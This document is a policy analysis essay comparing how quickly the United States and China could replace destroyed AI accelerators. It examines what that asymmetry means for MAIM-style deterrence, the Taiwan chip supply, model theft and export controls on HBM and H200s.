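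Chinese designers together make about 75,000 to 90,000 H100e a month. Smugglers probably add around 30,000, though 10,000 to 60,000 is plausible. A reasonable total is 110,000 a month, with a range of 85,000 to 150,000. The total excludes computing power rented abroad, since Epoch AI's smuggling estimate covers only chips physically moved into China. It also excludes licensed Nvidia H200s because Nvidia has stopped shipping them.

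The American figure is about 2 million a month. Counting only Nvidia's chips would lower it to 1.4 million. Including Amazon's and AMD's accelerators and some growth late in the year might raise it to 2.5 million, though this is a rough figure because those companies' shipments are harder to estimate.

With these supplies, China would need 0.9 months to replace a loss of 100,000 H100e, and the United States would need a day and a half. The ratio between the two times falls from 26 to 18, mainly because smuggling and smaller Chinese designers add to China's supply.

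### Equal shares of what each country has

Losing 100,000 H100e would be a serious loss for China and a minor one for the United States, which has more than seven times as much installed compute. If each country instead lost a tenth of its installed compute, China would lose about 400,000 H100e and the United States about 3 million. These losses would equal 3.6 months of supply for China and 1.5 months for the United States, a ratio of only 2.4.

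The ratio shrinks because America has used its large supply to build a large stock. China's stock of 4 million H100e equals about 36 months of its current supply, while America's 30 million equals about 15 months of its own. If both sides lose the same share of their stock, the comparison depends only on these two numbers of months, not on the absolute size of American production. China does worse because its stock is growing more slowly in proportion to its size.

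The Chinese stock and supply figures don't quite agree, however, and correcting either one narrows the gap between the two countries. China had about 1.9 million H100e at the start of 2026. Adding 110,000 a month gives 3.2 million by the end of the year, well short of 4 million. If the stock is really 3.2 million, a tenth of it equals 2.9 months of supply and the ratio falls to 1.9. If the stock is really 4 million and the supply estimate is too low, China must have received about 175,000 a month, and the ratio is 1.5.

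A Chinese official figure also suggests a smaller stock. A reader commenting on ChinaTalk's tally pointed to a government speech that put the country's AI computing power at 1.59 million petaflops at the end of 2025. That equals 1.6 million H100e if officials counted 16-bit operations, but only half as much if they counted 8-bit operations. The reader didn't specify which.

The estimate of the American stock depends less on its starting point, because so much of the stock arrived in 2026. The Decoder's *Global AI compute hits 15 million H100 equivalents, Epoch AI finds* (2026) reports a world total of just over 15 million in early January, compared with the 20 million that ChinaTalk used in April. Starting from the lower total would reduce the American figure by about 3.6 million, or about two months of supply.

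### The largest cluster on each side

The Ulanqab campus in Inner Mongolia holds 123,000 H100e, or 1.1 months of Chinese supply. Colossus 2 holds 1,475,000, or 0.7 months of American supply. The American site is 12 times as large, but American supply is 18 times as large, so China would need only about 1.5 times as long to replace its site.

Errors in the site estimates could reverse that result. Epoch AI's *Largest AI data centers ranked by power capacity, 2026* says its estimates of a site's power demand for computing, in megawatts, fall within a factor of 1.4 of the true value about 80% of the time. If the estimates of computing capacity are uncertain by the same factor, Ulanqab could hold 88,000 to 172,000 H100e and Colossus 2 could hold 1.05 to 2.07 million. Opposite errors at the two sites could put the ratio anywhere from 0.8 to 3.

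Chinese sites have been especially hard to measure. An Epoch AI dataset from around June 2026 still put Alibaba's Zhangbei campus at 130,000 H100e, four times the current estimate. The Federal Reserve (2026), using Epoch's data on clusters, treats the Chinese figures as lower bounds because they include only verified systems. If China has an undisclosed cluster twice the size of Ulanqab, its loss would equal 2.2 months of supply, and the ratio would double to 3.

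### If Taiwan's factories stop

Without Taiwan, American supply would fall by about 90%, to 200,000 H100e a month, with a range of 60,000 to 250,000 depending on packaging capacity outside Taiwan.

China would lose supply too, because TSMC makes most of the Nvidia chips smuggled into the country. China would be left with its domestic production of about 80,000 H100e a month. *Taiwan war timelines might be shorter than AI timelines* argues that a war would disrupt Chinese chipmaking less than Taiwanese, since a blockade would make Chinese production harder without stopping it. That seems right for the first months, when SMIC and CXMT could draw on stockpiled parts and materials, but it is less certain after a year or two.

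Colossus 2 would then equal more than seven months of American supply, and Ulanqab one and a half months of Chinese supply. The comparison reverses because the United States would still have clusters sized for the output of factories it could no longer use.

Even 200,000 a month could be optimistic. Insurance Journal notes that Taiwan also has large makers of older kinds of chips, such as UMC and PSMC. Servers need many such chips, for example to manage power, so the lack of one cheap part could keep a finished accelerator out of use. The same shortage could affect Chinese servers, but China has more factories of its own for these chips.

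| Loss | Supply counted | China, months | US, months | China's months ÷ US months |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | Huawei and Nvidia, total output | 1.4 (0.9–1.7) | 0.05 | 26 (17–32) |
| 100,000 H100e | Huawei with Chinese HBM only, and Nvidia | 10 (3.5–20) | 0.05 | 190 (70–380) |
| 100,000 H100e | National supply | 0.9 (0.7–1.2) | 0.05 (0.04–0.07) | 18 (9–29) |
| 10% of installed compute | National supply | 3.6 (2.0–5.9) | 1.5 (1.2–2.5) | 2.4 (0.8–4.9) |
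| Largest cluster | National supply | 1.1 (0.8–1.4) | 0.7 (0.6–1.1) | 1.5 (0.8–2.5) |
| 100,000 H100e | Without Taiwan | 1.3 (1.1–1.7) | 0.5 (0.4–1.7) | 2.5 (0.7–4.2) |
| 10% of installed compute | Without Taiwan | 5.0 (3.3–8.3) | 15 (12–58) | 0.3 (0.06–0.7) |
| Largest cluster | Without Taiwan | 1.5 (1.4–2.1) | 7.4 (5.9–25) | 0.2 (0.06–0.35) |

Losses are measured in months of supply, so a project that received a quarter of the supply would wait four times as long for its chips. The ranges for installed compute are based on 3 to 5 million H100e in China and 30 to 35 million in the United States. The upper figure of 20 months for Chinese HBM assumes that CXMT and the smaller memory maker XMC supply only half as much as Epoch expects. The rows for the largest clusters do not account for errors in the site estimates. The widest ranges combine unfavourable values of several inputs, so the true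 values are probably nearer the middle.

### The assumptions that matter most

The ratio of China's recovery time to that of the US depends more on which losses are compared than on any uncertainty about chip production. Using national supply, the ratio is 18 if both countries lose the same number of chips and 1.5 if each loses its largest cluster. Using Huawei's 4% of Nvidia's output to measure how slowly China would recover assumes equal losses, which would be odd given how much the two countries' sites differ in size.

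After that, the share of new chips diverted to the struck project matters most. If Beijing gave Ulanqab 1.5 times the share that Colossus 2 received in America, the two would wait equally long for chips. Beijing could easily give it more. Ulanqab would wait just over two months if it got half of all new chips in China, while Colossus 2 would wait more than seven months if it got a tenth of those in America.

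Each site could replace lost chips with those intended for its expansion. Between April and the end of November 2026, Colossus 2 grew from 560,000 to 1,475,000 H100e, according to Epoch AI's dated record of the site and its latest directory. That is about 117,000 a month, or 6% of American supply. If its owner kept receiving chips at that pace and got no priority, replacing everything would take more than a year. Ulanqab's planned growth to 388,000 H100e by late 2027 implies about 22,000 a month, a fifth of Chinese supply. Those chips alone would restore the site in less than six months, but they would no longer be available for its expansion.

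Imports could also eliminate the difference in how long each side would need to replace its largest cluster. Washington licensed up to 750,000 H200s for 2026. If they had arrived evenly over the year, China's supply would have been about 172,000 a month, and replacing Ulanqab would have taken about three weeks, the same as replacing Colossus 2 would take the United States. McGuire considered imports of 3 million H200s in 2026, which he thinks is more computing power than China could produce itself until 2028 or 2029 at the earliest. With that supply, China could replace Ulanqab in ten days.

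The H200s that Beijing has left in Hong Kong could cover most or all of one such loss. Even 80,000 chips, the low estimate, would cut the shortfall at Ulanqab to about 12 days of Chinese supply.

Smuggling matters less than its prominence in the debate suggests. Without smuggling, replacing the loss of Ulanqab would take about 1.5 months of supply, compared with 0.9 months if smuggling doubled to 60,000 a month. But smuggling estimates can change easily. ChinaTalk raised its median estimate for 2025 from 240,000 to 312,000 H100e solely because of news of the Super Micro case.

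Replacement time also depends on whether chips are counted by arithmetic or by memory bandwidth. By bandwidth, Huawei's planned chips for 2026 equal about 1.15 million H100s, and Nvidia's equal about 20 million on Epoch AI's figures. Nvidia's total is then about 18 times Huawei's, compared with 26 times by arithmetic. If Huawei can use only Chinese HBM, the ratio falls from nearly 200 to 71, and Huawei needs about four months instead of ten to replace the bandwidth of 100,000 H100s. Inference capacity would therefore be somewhat easier for China to restore than the H100e figures imply, as long as it could get 950DTs.

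### When buildings and power take longer than chips

If the buildings survived, a quarter of American chip supply would refill Colossus 2 in about three months, and installation would take another month. If the buildings were destroyed, the replacement chips would probably be ready before the new buildings. Colossus 2 took 21 months to grow from cleared land to its present size. GlobeSt's *A New Map Tracks the Race to Build Massive AI Data Centers* (2026), which describes Epoch's tracking of very large sites, gives construction times from just over a year to about 3.6 years.

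If new buildings and power took 12 months and installation took one, the formula implies that chips would further delay the replacement of Colossus 2 only if its owner received less than about 7% of American supply. That is close to the owner's present share, so without priority, getting the chips would take about as long as constructing the buildings. With priority, the chips would arrive sooner, and construction would determine the completion date.

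For Ulanqab, where the buildings would take 12 months and fitting out the halls would take three, the threshold is about 12% of Chinese supply. The Chinese state could probably secure that much for an important project. Construction would then determine the struck project's wait in China too, and export controls would have little effect on it.

A company doesn't have to rebuild on the same spot, however. American operators already have to find room and power for about 2 million H100e every month. When a government diverts chips from one buyer to another, the first buyer has an empty hall that the struck company could rent. Renting works well for inference and for training that can run across several sites, but less well for a single run that needs a million chips' worth of computing power on one campus, because few halls of that size open in any one month.

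Construction also runs late. In mid-2026, Epoch AI expected a site in Cedar Rapids, Iowa, to reach 990,000 H100e by 15 November and Meta's Prometheus to pass 1 million in October. At the end of November, Prometheus had 770,000 and Cedar Rapids was not among the five largest sites. Some of the difference may come from revised estimates, but a company counting on another company's new data hall should expect delays of a few months.

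China's documented AI sites have been built more slowly than its reputation for fast construction suggests. At Huawei's Horinger campus, workers began clearing land in October 2023 and the first building opened 20 months later, according to Epoch AI. After 34 months the campus drew 170 megawatts, an average of 5 megawatts a month, compared with about 59 at Colossus 2. Measuring by power rather than H100e avoids penalising Chinese builders for weaker chips.

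Colossus 2 is an unusually fast American project, so the typical gap is smaller. Chinese builders may also have had little reason to hurry. Racks in the Horinger area are reportedly about 76% occupied, which suggests that operators have more space than chips. The empty racks could house accelerators after an attack if the buildings have enough power and cooling to fill them.

Power could be a bigger problem for China than construction. Epoch AI projects that Horinger's next building will need 135 megawatts for Ascend 950DTs totaling about 37,000 H100e. At 3.6 kilowatts per H100e, that is twice as much as at Ulanqab, which probably uses the older 910C. If the projection is right, restoring Ulanqab's computing power with 950DTs would take nearly 450 megawatts, and its present 221 megawatts would support only half of it. The projection may be too high, because Epoch had to infer much of it before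 the building was finished.

An American operator would be more likely to have spare power. Nvidia claims that its new Rubin chips deliver 5.4 times the performance per megawatt of its Blackwell chips. The gain in ordinary 8-bit arithmetic is probably much smaller, but any gain would let a site restore its old capacity with less electricity.

### From lost chips to lost progress

How much a loss delays AI development depends on how fast new chips arrive afterwards. Imagine that a country reaches some milestone when its total installed compute reaches a certain level, and that supply keeps doubling every nine months. If the attack destroys D H100e and the country would otherwise have reached the milestone t months later, the delay is

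ln(1 + g × D / (F × e^(g × t))) / g

The exponential term is the growth in monthly supply between the attack and the milestone. A later milestone means more chips arrive each month by then, so replacing the lost ones takes less time.

| Loss | Milestone due 18 months later | Milestone due 36 months later |
|---|---|---|
| 90% of American compute (27 million H100e) | 3 months' delay | Under 1 month |
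| 90% of Chinese compute (3.6 million H100e) | 6 months' delay | 2 months |
| Colossus 2 | 5 days | 1 to 2 days |
| Ulanqab | 8 days | 2 days |

These delays are short because the calculation assumes that growth continues undisturbed. If Chinese supply stayed at 110,000 H100e a month, replacing 90% of the country's compute would take 33 months. The figures are also national totals, so a project that lost its only large cluster could fall behind by far more than eight days.

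A 2026 simulation of the same problem models AI research more realistically. It measures progress in effective compute, which combines the amount of hardware with the efficiency of the software. If a new training method halves the arithmetic needed for a given ability, the same chips provide twice as much effective compute.

The simulation first sets the amount of effective compute needed for a milestone, such as superintelligence. It then forecasts how much hardware each country will have. China starts with about 14% of the world's compute, including rented machines, based on ChinaTalk's estimates. Its share falls to 9% by the time of the attack as imports and rentals dwindle. A separate model of software progress estimates how quickly researchers find better methods, which depends partly on how much compute they have for experiments. Finally, the simulation removes some of the hardware,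 runs the forecast again and compares the new milestone dates with the original ones.

Destroying 50 to 90% of a country's present compute had very little effect on the overall timeline, for much the same reason as in the table. Halting production at the chip factories caused a peak delay nearly ten times as long. This difference shrank as the milestone came closer, because by then the country already had most of the chips it needed in its data centres. Losing both the factories and the installed chips did not raise the peak delay much, but it kept the delay long even for later attacks.

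Repeatedly destroying new chips as they came online was the most effective attack. Even so, no attack in the last year before superintelligence delayed it by more than three years. Overall, the simulation suggests that attacks on chips would delay superintelligence by one to five years, though the longer delays would require destroying far more than a few clusters.

Governments could shorten the delay by pooling the chips that survived. In the simulation, the state gave the leading company 90% of surviving compute and 90% of all later additions, and the company used all its compute for research and development. This nearly eliminated the delay, even when the country had lost both factories and installed chips. In some milder cases, the company ended up with more compute than it would have had without an attack.

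If the leading company holds, for example, 20% of national compute and an attack destroys half of every company's chips, pooling 90% of the surviving chips would give that company 45% of the original total, more than twice what it had. The attack would have to destroy about 78% of the chips before the company was worse off. The simulation also assumes that the company had been using 37% of its compute to serve customers. If that share moves to research too, the attack would have to destroy 86% before the company had less compute for research than it started with.

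Pooling would probably work less well in practice. Beijing could assign all the surviving chips to DeepSeek in a day, but DeepSeek could not run one large training job across them because they would be of many kinds and scattered over many sites. Pooling would help research more than it would help the largest training runs, because many experiments are small enough to run on separate clusters. Taking 90% of the chips would also shut down most commercial AI services, which a government might accept for a few months but would struggle to sustain for years.

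The simulation also makes recovery look easier by assuming that the attacked country keeps to its original building plans. Investors and insurers would hesitate to back new data centres that might be attacked, so the state would have to fund them. The results also depend heavily on how quickly AI systems speed up their own development, which nobody can yet measure well. If software progress is slower than assumed, the country needs more hardware to reach the same milestone, and losing chips could delay it for longer.

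## What unequal replacement means for mutual deterrence

The United States would be much harder to deter than China by threats to its AI clusters. Destroying the equivalent of a year's supply of new accelerators would mean destroying about 24 million H100e in the United States, four-fifths of its installed total, but only 1.3 million in China, a third of its total. Mutual Assured AI Malfunction (MAIM) depends on both countries staying vulnerable, so this difference weakens it. China could reverse the difference by stopping Taiwan's chip production, but it would risk a much larger war.

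### What the MAIM proposal asks of each side

Dan Hendrycks, director of the Center for AI Safety, former Google chief executive Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang, then head of Scale AI, proposed mutual assured AI malfunction (MAIM) in their 2025 paper *Superintelligence Strategy*. They warned that a country with sole control of superintelligence, meaning AI far better than people at nearly all mental work, might overpower every rival, even one with nuclear weapons. A country might also lose control of such a system, endangering its rivals as much as itself. Either prospect would give other states a reason to sabotage the project before it succeeded.

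Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang want to turn this danger into a deterrent. They argue that neither government would make a bid for dominance if each knew that doing so would invite sabotage. Their clearest example of such a bid is an "intelligence recursion", in which AI systems do AI research without people and each generation builds the next. In *AI Deterrence Is Our Best Option*, a reply to critics, Hendrycks and Khoja (2025) say that in most projections a recursion would take months or years to produce superintelligence. A rival would then have time to notice and respond.

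*Refining MAIM* (2025), an analysis by the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), lists the threats from mildest to most severe as covert sabotage, open cyberattacks, physical attacks and wider hostilities against targets unrelated to AI. A government would start with the mildest to give its rival a chance to back down. Either country could make these threats. *The Nuclear-Level Risk of Superintelligent AI*, a TIME essay by the proposal's three authors, describes a scenario in which China is in the lead and the United States is looking for a response.

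MAIM resembles nuclear deterrence less than its name suggests. A nuclear power deters attack by threatening to retaliate with weapons that would survive it. Under MAIM, a state acts first to stop a project it fears, so the project has to remain vulnerable. Hendrycks and Khoja therefore advise against hardening AI sites so heavily that a rival sees it as a drastic escalation, and they want inspections so each side can see what the other is doing. Replacing destroyed accelerators quickly reduces this vulnerability about as much as housing them in a bunker would.

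MAIM is one of three parts of *Superintelligence Strategy*. Mazarr summarises the other two as nonproliferation and competitiveness in *Promoting Stability on the Path to Superintelligence*, an essay for the American policy institute RAND. Nonproliferation includes preventing the uncontrolled spread of advanced chips, and competitiveness means making sure others don't reach superintelligence first. In practice, both involve keeping chips from China.

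Withholding chips strengthens MAIM by lengthening the time China would need to replace a lost cluster, which gives Beijing more reason to avoid provoking an attack. But it also strains MAIM, because it widens the gap in computing power that would tempt China to attack, without making American clusters any more vulnerable. With moderate controls, both countries still have a lot to lose. If controls worked extremely well, China would have few chips left to lose and much more to fear from the United States. Hendrycks and Khoja recognise the danger of that position, and think a country with a weak AI programme, such as Russia, might prefer preventive war if it lost hope of disrupting its rivals' projects or stealing their models.

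### When the threat of an attack is enough

A government will hold back if the expected cost of being struck exceeds the expected gain from racing. If we measure both in months of lead over the rival, the condition is

p × (T + K) > G

where G is the lead the country expects to gain by racing, p is the chance that racing provokes an attack, T is the number of months the project would stand still afterwards, and K is every other cost of the attack, converted into months. The conversion is crude, but it shows what replacement changes. A report by RAND models the same choice more fully, weighing the perceived advantage of being first against the perceived risks of speeding up.

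Suppose a country expects to gain six months by racing, the chance of an attack is 50%, and K is zero. If it could rebuild in four months, its expected loss would be two months, so it would race. If rebuilding took 18 months, its expected loss would be nine months, so it would hold back. Racing and holding back are equally good if rebuilding takes 12 months.

Colossus 2 would recover in about four months if its buildings survived and its owner got a quarter of new American chips. Ulanqab would take about five months with half of Chinese supply, including the time to fit out its halls, or about 14 months with a tenth. Beijing could therefore determine whether Ulanqab recovers within the 12-month threshold by choosing who gets new chips. These figures assume that the project has no other cluster to move to. SpaceXAI's competitors have several sites each, so losing one would set them back less.

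Rehman, Mueller and Mazarr (2025), in *Seeking stability in the competition for AI advantage*, also published by RAND, object that halting an AI programme is about as bad for a country as having it sabotaged, because the country loses the programme either way. In the formula, that makes T equal to G and K equal to zero, so unless an attack is certain, the threat fails and the country might as well keep racing in the hope of avoiding one.

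Whether a country would be better off halting a dangerous AI project than being attacked depends heavily on how quickly it can replace its chips. A country that halts keeps its chips and can use them to sell AI services or to resume the project later. If an attacker destroys the chips, the country also loses those uses until it can replace them. Being struck is much worse than halting if rebuilding takes two years, but it may be less harmful than halting if rebuilding takes two months.

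MIRI's analysis lists seven conditions for deterrence, including that the threatened harm must outweigh the gain. It separates deterrence by denial, which makes the rival expect to fail, from deterrence by punishment, which makes the rival worse off even if it succeeds. MIRI expects sabotage to delay AI projects without stopping them, and doubts that delay alone would deter a state that hopes for world dominance. To deter such a state, the attacker would have to add punishment, such as strikes on targets unrelated to AI. In terms of the formula, a state that can't make T long has to make K large, which is far more likely to start a war.

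MIRI's evidence that sabotage only delays AI development is thin. In the tabletop exercises it describes, the American and Chinese teams often sabotaged each other's projects, but both kept making progress at a slower pace. MIRI calls this a limited sample.

Hendrycks and Khoja reply that MAIM can be useful even if it doesn't stop a determined rival. The rival would have to spend money on protection that it could have spent on research, and might choose less dangerous methods to avoid the most severe threats. If it still carried on, other states would at least learn what it intended. This is a reasonable defence of making threats, but it lowers the aim from preventing a bid for dominance to slowing one down.

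An attacker could also strike again whenever the cluster was rebuilt, so it would risk war more often against a country that rebuilds quickly. A rebuild time of four months would allow three attacks a year, compared with two every three years if rebuilding took 18 months. If each attack had a 10% chance of starting a war (an illustrative figure), the yearly risk would be 27% with the four-month rebuild and about 7% with the 18-month one. *Mutual sabotage of AI probably won't work*, by Wildeford and Delaney, points out that such attacks may be deterrable, since the United States declared in 2018 that it might answer a sufficiently damaging cyberattack with nuclear weapons.

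### Is China deterred more than America?

The argument that MAIM is one-sided starts with the number of accelerators an attacker would have to destroy. If the 12-month threshold applies to both countries, that number is a year's supply, which is 1.3 million of China's roughly 4 million H100e and 24 million of the United States' roughly 30 million. If supply keeps doubling every nine months in both countries, the figures rise to 2.2 million and 39 million. The American figure would then exceed the country's total stock, so an attack on American clusters alone could not set the United States back a year.

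The United States is harder to deter than China and also has more to gain from racing. It has better models and over seven times as much computing power, so an American bid for superintelligence is more likely to succeed. MAIM would then restrain China more, although China is less likely to make such a bid.

The contrast is much weaker if we count sites. America's five largest sites hold about 4.9 million H100e, or 2.4 months of American supply. The five largest documented Chinese sites hold 337,000, or 3.1 months of Chinese supply. An attacker that could reach only a handful of sites would therefore do similar damage in either country, measured in months of supply.

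To set China back a full year, the United States would also have to know where the chips are. The five documented sites hold only a quarter of the 1.3 million H100e it would need to destroy. The rest are in smaller data centres or ones that outside analysts haven't identified. American intelligence agencies surely know of more sites than Epoch AI does, but probably not all of them.

Both countries may be unable to carry out an attack on this scale. Mazarr says neither could hit hundreds of AI-related targets in the other's homeland without nuclear weapons. If that is correct, the difference between 1.3 million and 24 million matters less than it seems, because both are out of reach. MAIM would then depend on smaller attacks, and both countries could repair the damage from those within months.

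China may also have threats that don't depend on destroying chips. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) describes a hypothetical case in which the United States holds about 80% of the world's AI chips and has a system that can do almost all remote work. China threatens war unless American development slows down. The resulting agreement is also one-sided, but it restrains the United States. China does most of the inspecting because it has too little computing power to need much monitoring itself.

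China's leverage in that scenario comes entirely from the risk of nuclear war, so it doesn't depend on how fast the United States could replace accelerators. The one-sidedness argument therefore applies only to threats against clusters. Since China can't impose much delay by destroying clusters, it would have to rely on threats that are more dangerous to carry out and harder for Washington to believe.

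### Fast recovery and the temptation to strike first

A country that can replace its chips quickly has less to fear from retaliation in kind, so it might strike more readily. If the United States and China each destroyed a tenth of the other's installed compute, the United States would lose 1.5 months of supply and China would lose 3.6, a relative gain of about two months for the United States. If each destroyed the other's largest cluster, that gain would be less than two weeks.

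In peacetime, no sane government would risk a conflict between nuclear powers for such small gains. But in a crisis, if Washington believed that a Chinese project was two months from superintelligence, it might place great value on a two-month delay.

The country that recovers more slowly has stronger reasons to spread its chips over more sites, hide them, or attack before its position gets worse. In *Securing the AGI Laurel*, a paper from the think tank CSIS, Barath Harithas suggests that China could disguise large clusters as industrial sites that already use a lot of electricity, such as aluminium smelters. He thinks the United States might discover major Chinese advances one to two years late. He also reports that China is already training models across several data centres.

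Spreading a training run over distant sites limits the damage from any one attack, but it slows the exchange of data between chips. Harithas expects China to pool its chips instead, in clusters of 100,000 or more, so that at least one Chinese laboratory can keep up with American ones. Concentrating chips this way would increase what China could lose in a single attack, and slow replacement would make that loss worse.

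Hiding accelerators would make MAIM less stable even if it protected them. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, a research agenda from MIRI, think such a regime stays stable only if countries can see and sabotage each other's projects. AI Frontiers' *Superintelligence Deterrence Has an Observability Problem* (2025) argues that reliable observation is harder than the MAIM proposal assumes. If Washington couldn't tell whether a smelter contained 200,000 accelerators, it might plan for the worst. Rehman and his co-authors fear that such scrutiny of rival projects would produce a "hair-trigger balance of AI terror".

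China might also feel pressure to act early. Half of America's installed compute is about 15 million H100e today and will be 27 million in a year if the country keeps adding 2 million a month. Any Chinese plan to destroy a given share of American chips therefore gets harder every month. But evidence that an American project is dangerous will probably appear late, so acting early would mean attacking before Beijing knew whether an attack was necessary.

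Some RAND researchers would respond by making AI infrastructure easier to replace and harder to destroy. Mazarr argues that nuclear peace during the Cold War depended on neither side being able to win by striking first, and that MAIM does the opposite by building first strikes into the system. He wants the United States and China to promise not to attack each other's AI programmes, and the United States to disperse, conceal and duplicate its own infrastructure. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026) also proposes a more resilient AI industry, without trying to restrict the pace of progress.

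Under the resilience approach, America's fast replacement improves stability because China would gain little from an attack. But China can't match it while export controls restrict its supply, so only the US would be resilient. A reserve of spare chips would be the simplest remedy, and China almost has one in the unimported H200s in Hong Kong. Supporters of resilience should welcome such a reserve, while supporters of MAIM should worry that it lets China race more safely.

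Resilience reduces the reward for attacking but also removes a reason not to race, so the choice between the two approaches depends on which danger one fears more. Barnett and Scher rate the risk of war as high whether states threaten sabotage or the US government races ahead, but they rate the risk of losing control of AI as medium under sabotage threats and high under a US race. If they are right, sabotage threats would make losing control of AI less likely than an American race would, but would not make war less likely. *Against racing to AGI* (2025) also finds that escalation risk rises under both deterrence and racing.

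### Taiwan as a counter-threat

Taiwan's chip factories are a much better target for China than American clusters. If China stopped chip production there, American supply would fall by about 90%, to roughly 200,000 H100e a month. Replacing Colossus 2 and Stargate Abilene would then take a full year of American supply, compared with about five weeks of supply if Taiwan's factories were still running.

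Once existing stocks ran out, China would also lose most of its smuggled Nvidia chips, which make up a little over a quarter of its supply. If accelerators were all that mattered, giving up a quarter of its own supply to remove nine-tenths of America's would be a good trade for China.

A blockade or invasion of Taiwan would threaten the supply of chips for phones, cars and weapons as well as AI accelerators, and could bring the United States and its allies into a war. MIRI uses Taiwan as its textbook example of the United States deterring China, by threatening military intervention and severe economic measures if China attacks. China would have to defy that threat to carry out its own threat against Taiwan. If the United States believes its position on Taiwan already deters China, it won't slow down its AI development out of fear for TSMC.

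China has wanted control of Taiwan for decades, for reasons unrelated to AI. This makes its threat to move against Taiwan more believable, but it could also make the threat a weaker deterrent, because a threat deters only if holding back removes the danger. If Washington expects China to move against Taiwan whatever American AI companies do, slowing those companies down would not make the US safer. That expectation might even be a reason to install as many Taiwanese chips as possible beforehand.

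The threat is also weaker because a production halt delays a project much less once most of its chips are installed. China would therefore have to act years in advance, when there would be little evidence that the project was dangerous. New factories and packaging plants in Arizona will slowly reduce American dependence on Taiwan. China's counter-threat is probably strongest now and over the next few years.

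Taiwan therefore makes the United States vulnerable again, but China would find that vulnerability hard to exploit. To discourage a single AI project, a state needs threats it can carry out in small steps, and shutting down TSMC is not such a threat. Short customs inspections or naval exercises could raise shipping costs and frighten investors, but they wouldn't remove the accelerators already in American data centres. China might still get some benefit without making the threat explicit, because American leaders know how much they would lose if a crisis over AI spread to Taiwan.

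### When the follower can copy the leader

Delay matters mainly because of what the rival does in the meantime. A commenter on Wildeford and Delaney's article, who apparently worked on the MAIM proposal, argues that a state's security depends on the gap in capabilities between the countries rather than on how capable either one is. The commenter counts stealing a rival's model as sabotage because it narrows the gap.

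The same delay can set the leader back more than a follower who can steal the leader's models. Suppose China is six months behind the United States and can have a stolen American model running eight months after the model is completed. If an attack stopped Chinese training for a year, China's own work would fall 18 months behind, but theft would limit the gap to eight months, so China would lose only two. The same one-year delay to the leading American project would turn a six-month lead into a six-month deficit.

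Wildeford and Delaney thought in 2025 that China was about six months behind the United States and could very likely steal a model if it wanted to. If both are still roughly true, attacks on Chinese training clusters would achieve little, while attacks on American ones could achieve a lot. This would offset some of America's advantage in replacing chips faster, because each month China spent rebuilding would matter less.

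One weakness of the argument is that a stolen model needs chips to run. An automated research programme might run hundreds of thousands of copies of a model at once. If both countries had the same model and devoted the same share of their installed compute to research, the United States could run about seven times as many copies as China. The two countries would have equal models only until the American copies produced a better one. If China lost a large cluster, it would be able to run even fewer copies, and stealing models would not replace the lost chips.

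Copying is also likely to get harder after an attack. American laboratories would lock down their models, limit who could work on them and probably move the most sensitive projects under government protection. If this raised the copying time in the example from eight to 16 months, China would lose ten months instead of two. Barnett and Scher note that MAIM needs security strong enough to keep models from terrorists and other non-state groups, but weak enough for rival governments to monitor and sabotage each other's projects. Laboratories can't easily aim for that range, and they wouldn't want to after an attack.

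The value of the follower's advantage depends on how fast AI progresses. At a moderate pace, a country eight months behind has slightly worse software and is in no great danger. During an intelligence recursion, the same eight months could leave it hopelessly outmatched. Copying therefore protects China best when neither side has much reason to attack, and least during a recursion, which is the situation MAIM is meant to address. Chinese leaders may not think in these terms.

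### Whether Beijing thinks it is in a race

MAIM assumes that China would rather risk war than let the United States reach superintelligence alone. The available evidence on Chinese thinking shows little sign of this. Mazarr, summarising reports on official perceptions, says Chinese experts don't expect a moment of profound disadvantage. They see the competition as gradual and think wide adoption of AI and influence through open models matter as much as having the most capable system.

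*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (October 2026) quotes a stronger claim by the researcher Séan Ó hÉigeartaigh, who concludes that the story of China racing the United States to superintelligence "is almost entirely constructed and promoted by US-associated actors". It also cites an October 2025 NBC News report that China was starting to talk about superintelligence, so Chinese opinion may be shifting. These are mostly outsiders' accounts, and Chinese officials who did fear an American superintelligence would have good reasons not to say so in public.

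Beijing's handling of the H200s is more direct evidence. If Beijing thought its survival depended on computing power, it would be unlikely to leave 80,000 to 600,000 good accelerators in Hong Kong to encourage companies to buy Huawei's. Concerns about hidden vulnerabilities could explain some of the caution, but China has bought and smuggled Nvidia chips for years despite them. The simpler explanation is that Beijing values building its own industry over the long term more than winning a short race.

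If so, China is not deterring the United States today. Beijing isn't threatening sabotage over a danger it doesn't perceive, and American companies aren't holding back for fear of sabotage. Wildeford and Delaney list the lack of mutual understanding as one of MAIM's main differences from nuclear deterrence. *Against racing to AGI* similarly argues that MAIM is circular because it works only if decision-makers already believe in it.

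Hendrycks and Khoja answer that intelligence services routinely spy on rivals and prepare ways to disrupt them, and that Chinese analysts are probably as aware of AI's strategic importance as American ones. They may be, but China's leaders also have to act on that awareness. Attitudes could change very quickly after a dramatic advance, and China would then start from its existing chip stock and supply, both of which today's export policy will partly determine.

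### Tighter memory controls or freer H200 sales

Washington could slow China's replacement of destroyed accelerators by tightening controls on HBM, or speed it up by letting China buy more H200s. The table shows how many accelerators an attacker would have to destroy in each case to deprive China of a year's supply.

| Case | Monthly supply, H100e | One year of supply, H100e | Share of installed compute |
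|---|---|---|---|
| China, late 2026 | 110,000 | 1.3 million | 33% |
| China, CXMT's HBM output halved | 98,000 | 1.2 million | 29% |
| China, with 750,000 H200s a year | 172,000 | 2.1 million | 52% |
| China, with 3 million H200s a year | 360,000 | 4.3 million | Over 100% |
| China, without Taiwan | 80,000 | 1.0 million | 24% |
| United States, late 2026 | 2 million | 24 million | 80% |
| United States, without Taiwan | 200,000 | 2.4 million | 8% |

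If CXMT keeps to its schedule, its memory could support roughly 25,000 H100e of Ascend 950DTs in January 2027. The second row assumes that tighter controls halve that amount. The shares are calculated against today's installed compute. After a year of importing 3 million H200s, China would have about 8 million H100e in total, and a year of supply would be about half of that.

Tighter HBM controls would have little effect at first. Losing Ulanqab would equal less than 1.3 months of Chinese supply, instead of 1.1. By 2028, Epoch AI expects Huawei to make about 1 million H100e a year with Chinese memory. Halving that output would have a much larger effect, increasing the time Huawei needs to replace 100,000 H100e from 1.2 months to 2.4. The tools CXMT buys now will determine how much memory it can make in 2028, so Washington would have to act well before it saw any benefit.

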